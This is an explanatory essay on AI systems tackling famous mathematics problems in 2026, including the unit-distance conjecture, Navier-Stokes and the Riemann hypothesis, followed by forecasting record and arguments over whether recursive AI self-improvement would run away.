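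Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent also depends on whether the job can be divided. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams that had the same tools and computing budgets. On a financial task with separable parts, a team with a coordinator scored 81 per cent higher than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every type of team scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than one agent.

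Mathematics suits machines well because it needs no experiments and the proof assistant Lean can check a finished argument. If longer thinking has large returns anywhere, it should have them in mathematics.

### The unit-distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of dots can be exactly one unit apart if you place a given number of dots on a flat sheet. Nine dots in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs. A grid with carefully chosen finer spacing does slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that.

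OpenAI announced in May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the company's researchers asked the model whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. The model used number theory to build a highly symmetrical lattice in many dimensions and projected it onto the plane. In a version refined by the mathematician Will Sawin, the number of pairs per dot grows by about 1 per cent each time the number of dots doubles, whereas Erdős's conjecture allowed almost no such growth.

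The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that nine outside mathematicians checked, shortened and improved the proof. They saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. The disproof does not settle the maximum number of pairs, because the best upper limit, from 1984, is still far above the number the new construction achieves.

The mathematician Thomas Bloom said that to find the counterexample, a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to assume Erdős was wrong, think of moving Erdős's construction into richer number systems, and know the specialised theory behind those systems well. Most experts believed the conjecture, as most later believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so few had looked hard for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks the experts who studied the model's answer would have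 found one themselves if they had spent the same amount of time looking.

This suggests that the model's main advantage was persistence. When thinking takes little time and effort, it is worth trying a tedious approach that is unlikely to work, which a mathematician with only one career would sensibly avoid. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture, which he believed would have required deep insight. He was relieved to learn that the result was a disproof.

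### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Problems, each with a $1 million prize, asks whether their solutions always stay smooth or the fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced a proof that the speed can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest.

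The successful group had about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, and it produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had run throughout, they would have done as much work as one agent running for 100 years. They produced roughly 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that the company told reporters a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

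No smaller group worked on the same problem, so nobody can tell how much time the extra copies saved. Nearly 100 agents had taken about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but that problem may have been easier.

People also contributed a good deal. OpenAI's researchers started the effort after hearing a rumour that others had solved two Millennium Problems. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once it looked promising, and passed the most useful ideas between groups. The strategy came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one whose speed becomes infinite. The combined outside force wasn't smooth, however, and Quanta Magazine describes making it smooth as the remaining hurdle.

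Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on closely related problems with Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their private work with its tools. OpenAI denied looking at their data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the company couldn't entirely rule out that anonymised data from their use had helped improve its models.

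OpenAI's proof passed Lean's checks, but Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger result, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite without any outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

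### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would mean that the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and if the hypothesis is true, a standard formula for counting them is off by less than 20 billion.

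An earlier attempt at a different problem produced a new result with far less computation. In August, Anthropic reported that an employee who wasn't a mathematician had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that lie on the critical line. The attempt used 31 million tokens, about one four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that James Maynard of Oxford saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis itself.

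The November proof took another route. Alpöge started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where a technique from calculus works. Alpöge chose the setting in which to look for a substitute for that technique that would work for whole numbers. Claude then supplied key steps, including how long a crucial chain of transformations had to be. In his announcement, which Zvi quotes, Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He conceded in a footnote that he wasn't yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The announcement's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, but, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out, Alpöge didn't disclose how much computing they used.

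The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after volunteers had compiled the code, confirmed with two tools that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and run several independent proof checkers. Maynard said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

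Understanding the proof has taken longer than checking it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote a 265-page account that still lacked readable proofs of several steps. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note on the central idea, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Around the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported that people had not yet fully and independently reviewed the longer written versions, which AI had helped prepare.

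We also can't be sure how far ahead of people Claude was. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing a separate proof of about 900 pages without AI, and mathematicians were still examining it. If it is correct, people would have settled the hypothesis at about the same time anyway.

### Failed attempts and missed forecasts

Headlines about solved problems leave out how often the same systems fail. In September, OpenAI attempted every open Millennium Problem and several other questions, but announced solutions only to Navier–Stokes and the related problem without viscosity. More than half of the roughly 300 billion tokens it used went to work outside Navier–Stokes. A month later, the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts. According to *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), OpenAI had withdrawn three of them, corrected another 12, and claimed Lean proofs for only about 42 per cent.

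Solved problems are also an unrepresentative sample. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who checked the unit-distance proof, suggested that the model was lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, though he guessed that such cases are common. A problem that needs a new theory might take much longer to solve with the same methods.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection, because people had named it in advance as the problem to watch. Most forecasters expected it to remain unsolved for longer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium Problem would fall by the end of 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of a solution was in the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the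 announcement. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only 35 days earlier.

A 10 per cent forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, since such events should happen one time in ten. But the Metaculus date had moved forward by several years before the proof appeared, so forecasters had been too slow to adjust. Some may then have adjusted too much. According to Zvi, a betting market on whether anyone would settle P versus NP before 2028 jumped from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent within about a week, which he called an overreaction.

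### Naam's calculation

Systems that are good at mathematics might also help design better AI, which could then design even better AI. Ramez Naam, who used computational chemistry to argue that hard problems would slow AI down, also offered a calculation against such a runaway process. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence J takes J² units of work, and that a mind of intelligence I can do I units. A mind of level 2 can then design only a mind of level √2, or about 1.4. That mind can design one of about level 1.2, and later generations get closer and closer to 1.

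The arithmetic is correct, but the decline comes from giving each mind a small, fixed amount of time. With ten times as long, the level-2 mind could do 20 units of work and design a mind of level 4.5. That mind would design one of level 6.7, and later generations would approach level 10. Ten copies could match this only if the work divided perfectly among them. If 5 per cent of it were serial, even unlimited copies would do no more than 20 times the work of one, so the levels would approach 20.

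Asking how long each improvement takes is more useful. Suppose a mind of intelligence I does I units of work a year until it has designed one twice as intelligent.

| Work to design a mind of level J | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | From 8 to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √J | 1 year | 8.5 months | 6 months |
| J | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| J^1.5 | 4 years | 5.7 years | 8 years |
| J² | 8 years | 16 years | 32 years |
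| 2^J | 8 years | 64 years | 8,192 years |

Under Naam's square law, intelligence keeps rising by about a quarter of a level per year. Runaway growth would require the design work to grow more slowly than J. Building on the previous design instead of starting from scratch would cut each time in the J² row by a quarter, but each doubling would still take twice as long as the last.

The result changes again if Naam's periods stay fixed but the available computing doubles with each generation. Starting from level 2, the next minds reach levels of about 1.4, 1.7, 2.6, 4.6 and 8.5, and intelligence soon nearly doubles every generation. If the work grew with the cube of J instead, intelligence would eventually rise by about 41 per cent per generation. If it grew as 2^J, each generation would gain only a little more than one level. In all three cases, long-run growth depends on the growing supply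 of hardware, so it would slow if that supply grew more slowly.

Nobody knows which row of the table is closest to the truth, partly because nobody has a scale for measuring whether one mind is twice as intelligent as another. Naam's calculation shows that runaway self-improvement isn't inevitable, but doesn't rule it out.

### Returns on reinvested thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already addressed this kind of argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He asked how much extra ability a mind gains by using its current ability to improve itself, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Diminishing returns on each separate kind of improvement don't settle that question, because a more capable mind also has more ability to put into improving itself.

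His evidence came partly from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to roughly three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's over a few million years. Natural selection didn't need vastly longer for each further gain in ability, as it would have if minds became steeply harder to improve. This counts against the bottom row of the table, but it doesn't distinguish between the other rows. It also mixes the effects of better brains with those of language and culture.

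Yudkowsky also argued that past technological progress is a poor guide, because the researchers' brains stayed the same while their products improved. For computer chips, Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Naam was therefore right that improvements get harder. But density had doubled about 21 times over that period, so each doubling made the next one only about 15 per cent harder on average.

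If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and each doubling had made them think twice as fast, they could have done 15 per cent more work in 57 per cent of the time. After a doubling that took two years, the next would have taken 14 months and the one after that eight. But chip design also involves building factories and testing samples. If those steps took six months per doubling, no doubling could take less than that, however fast the researchers thought.
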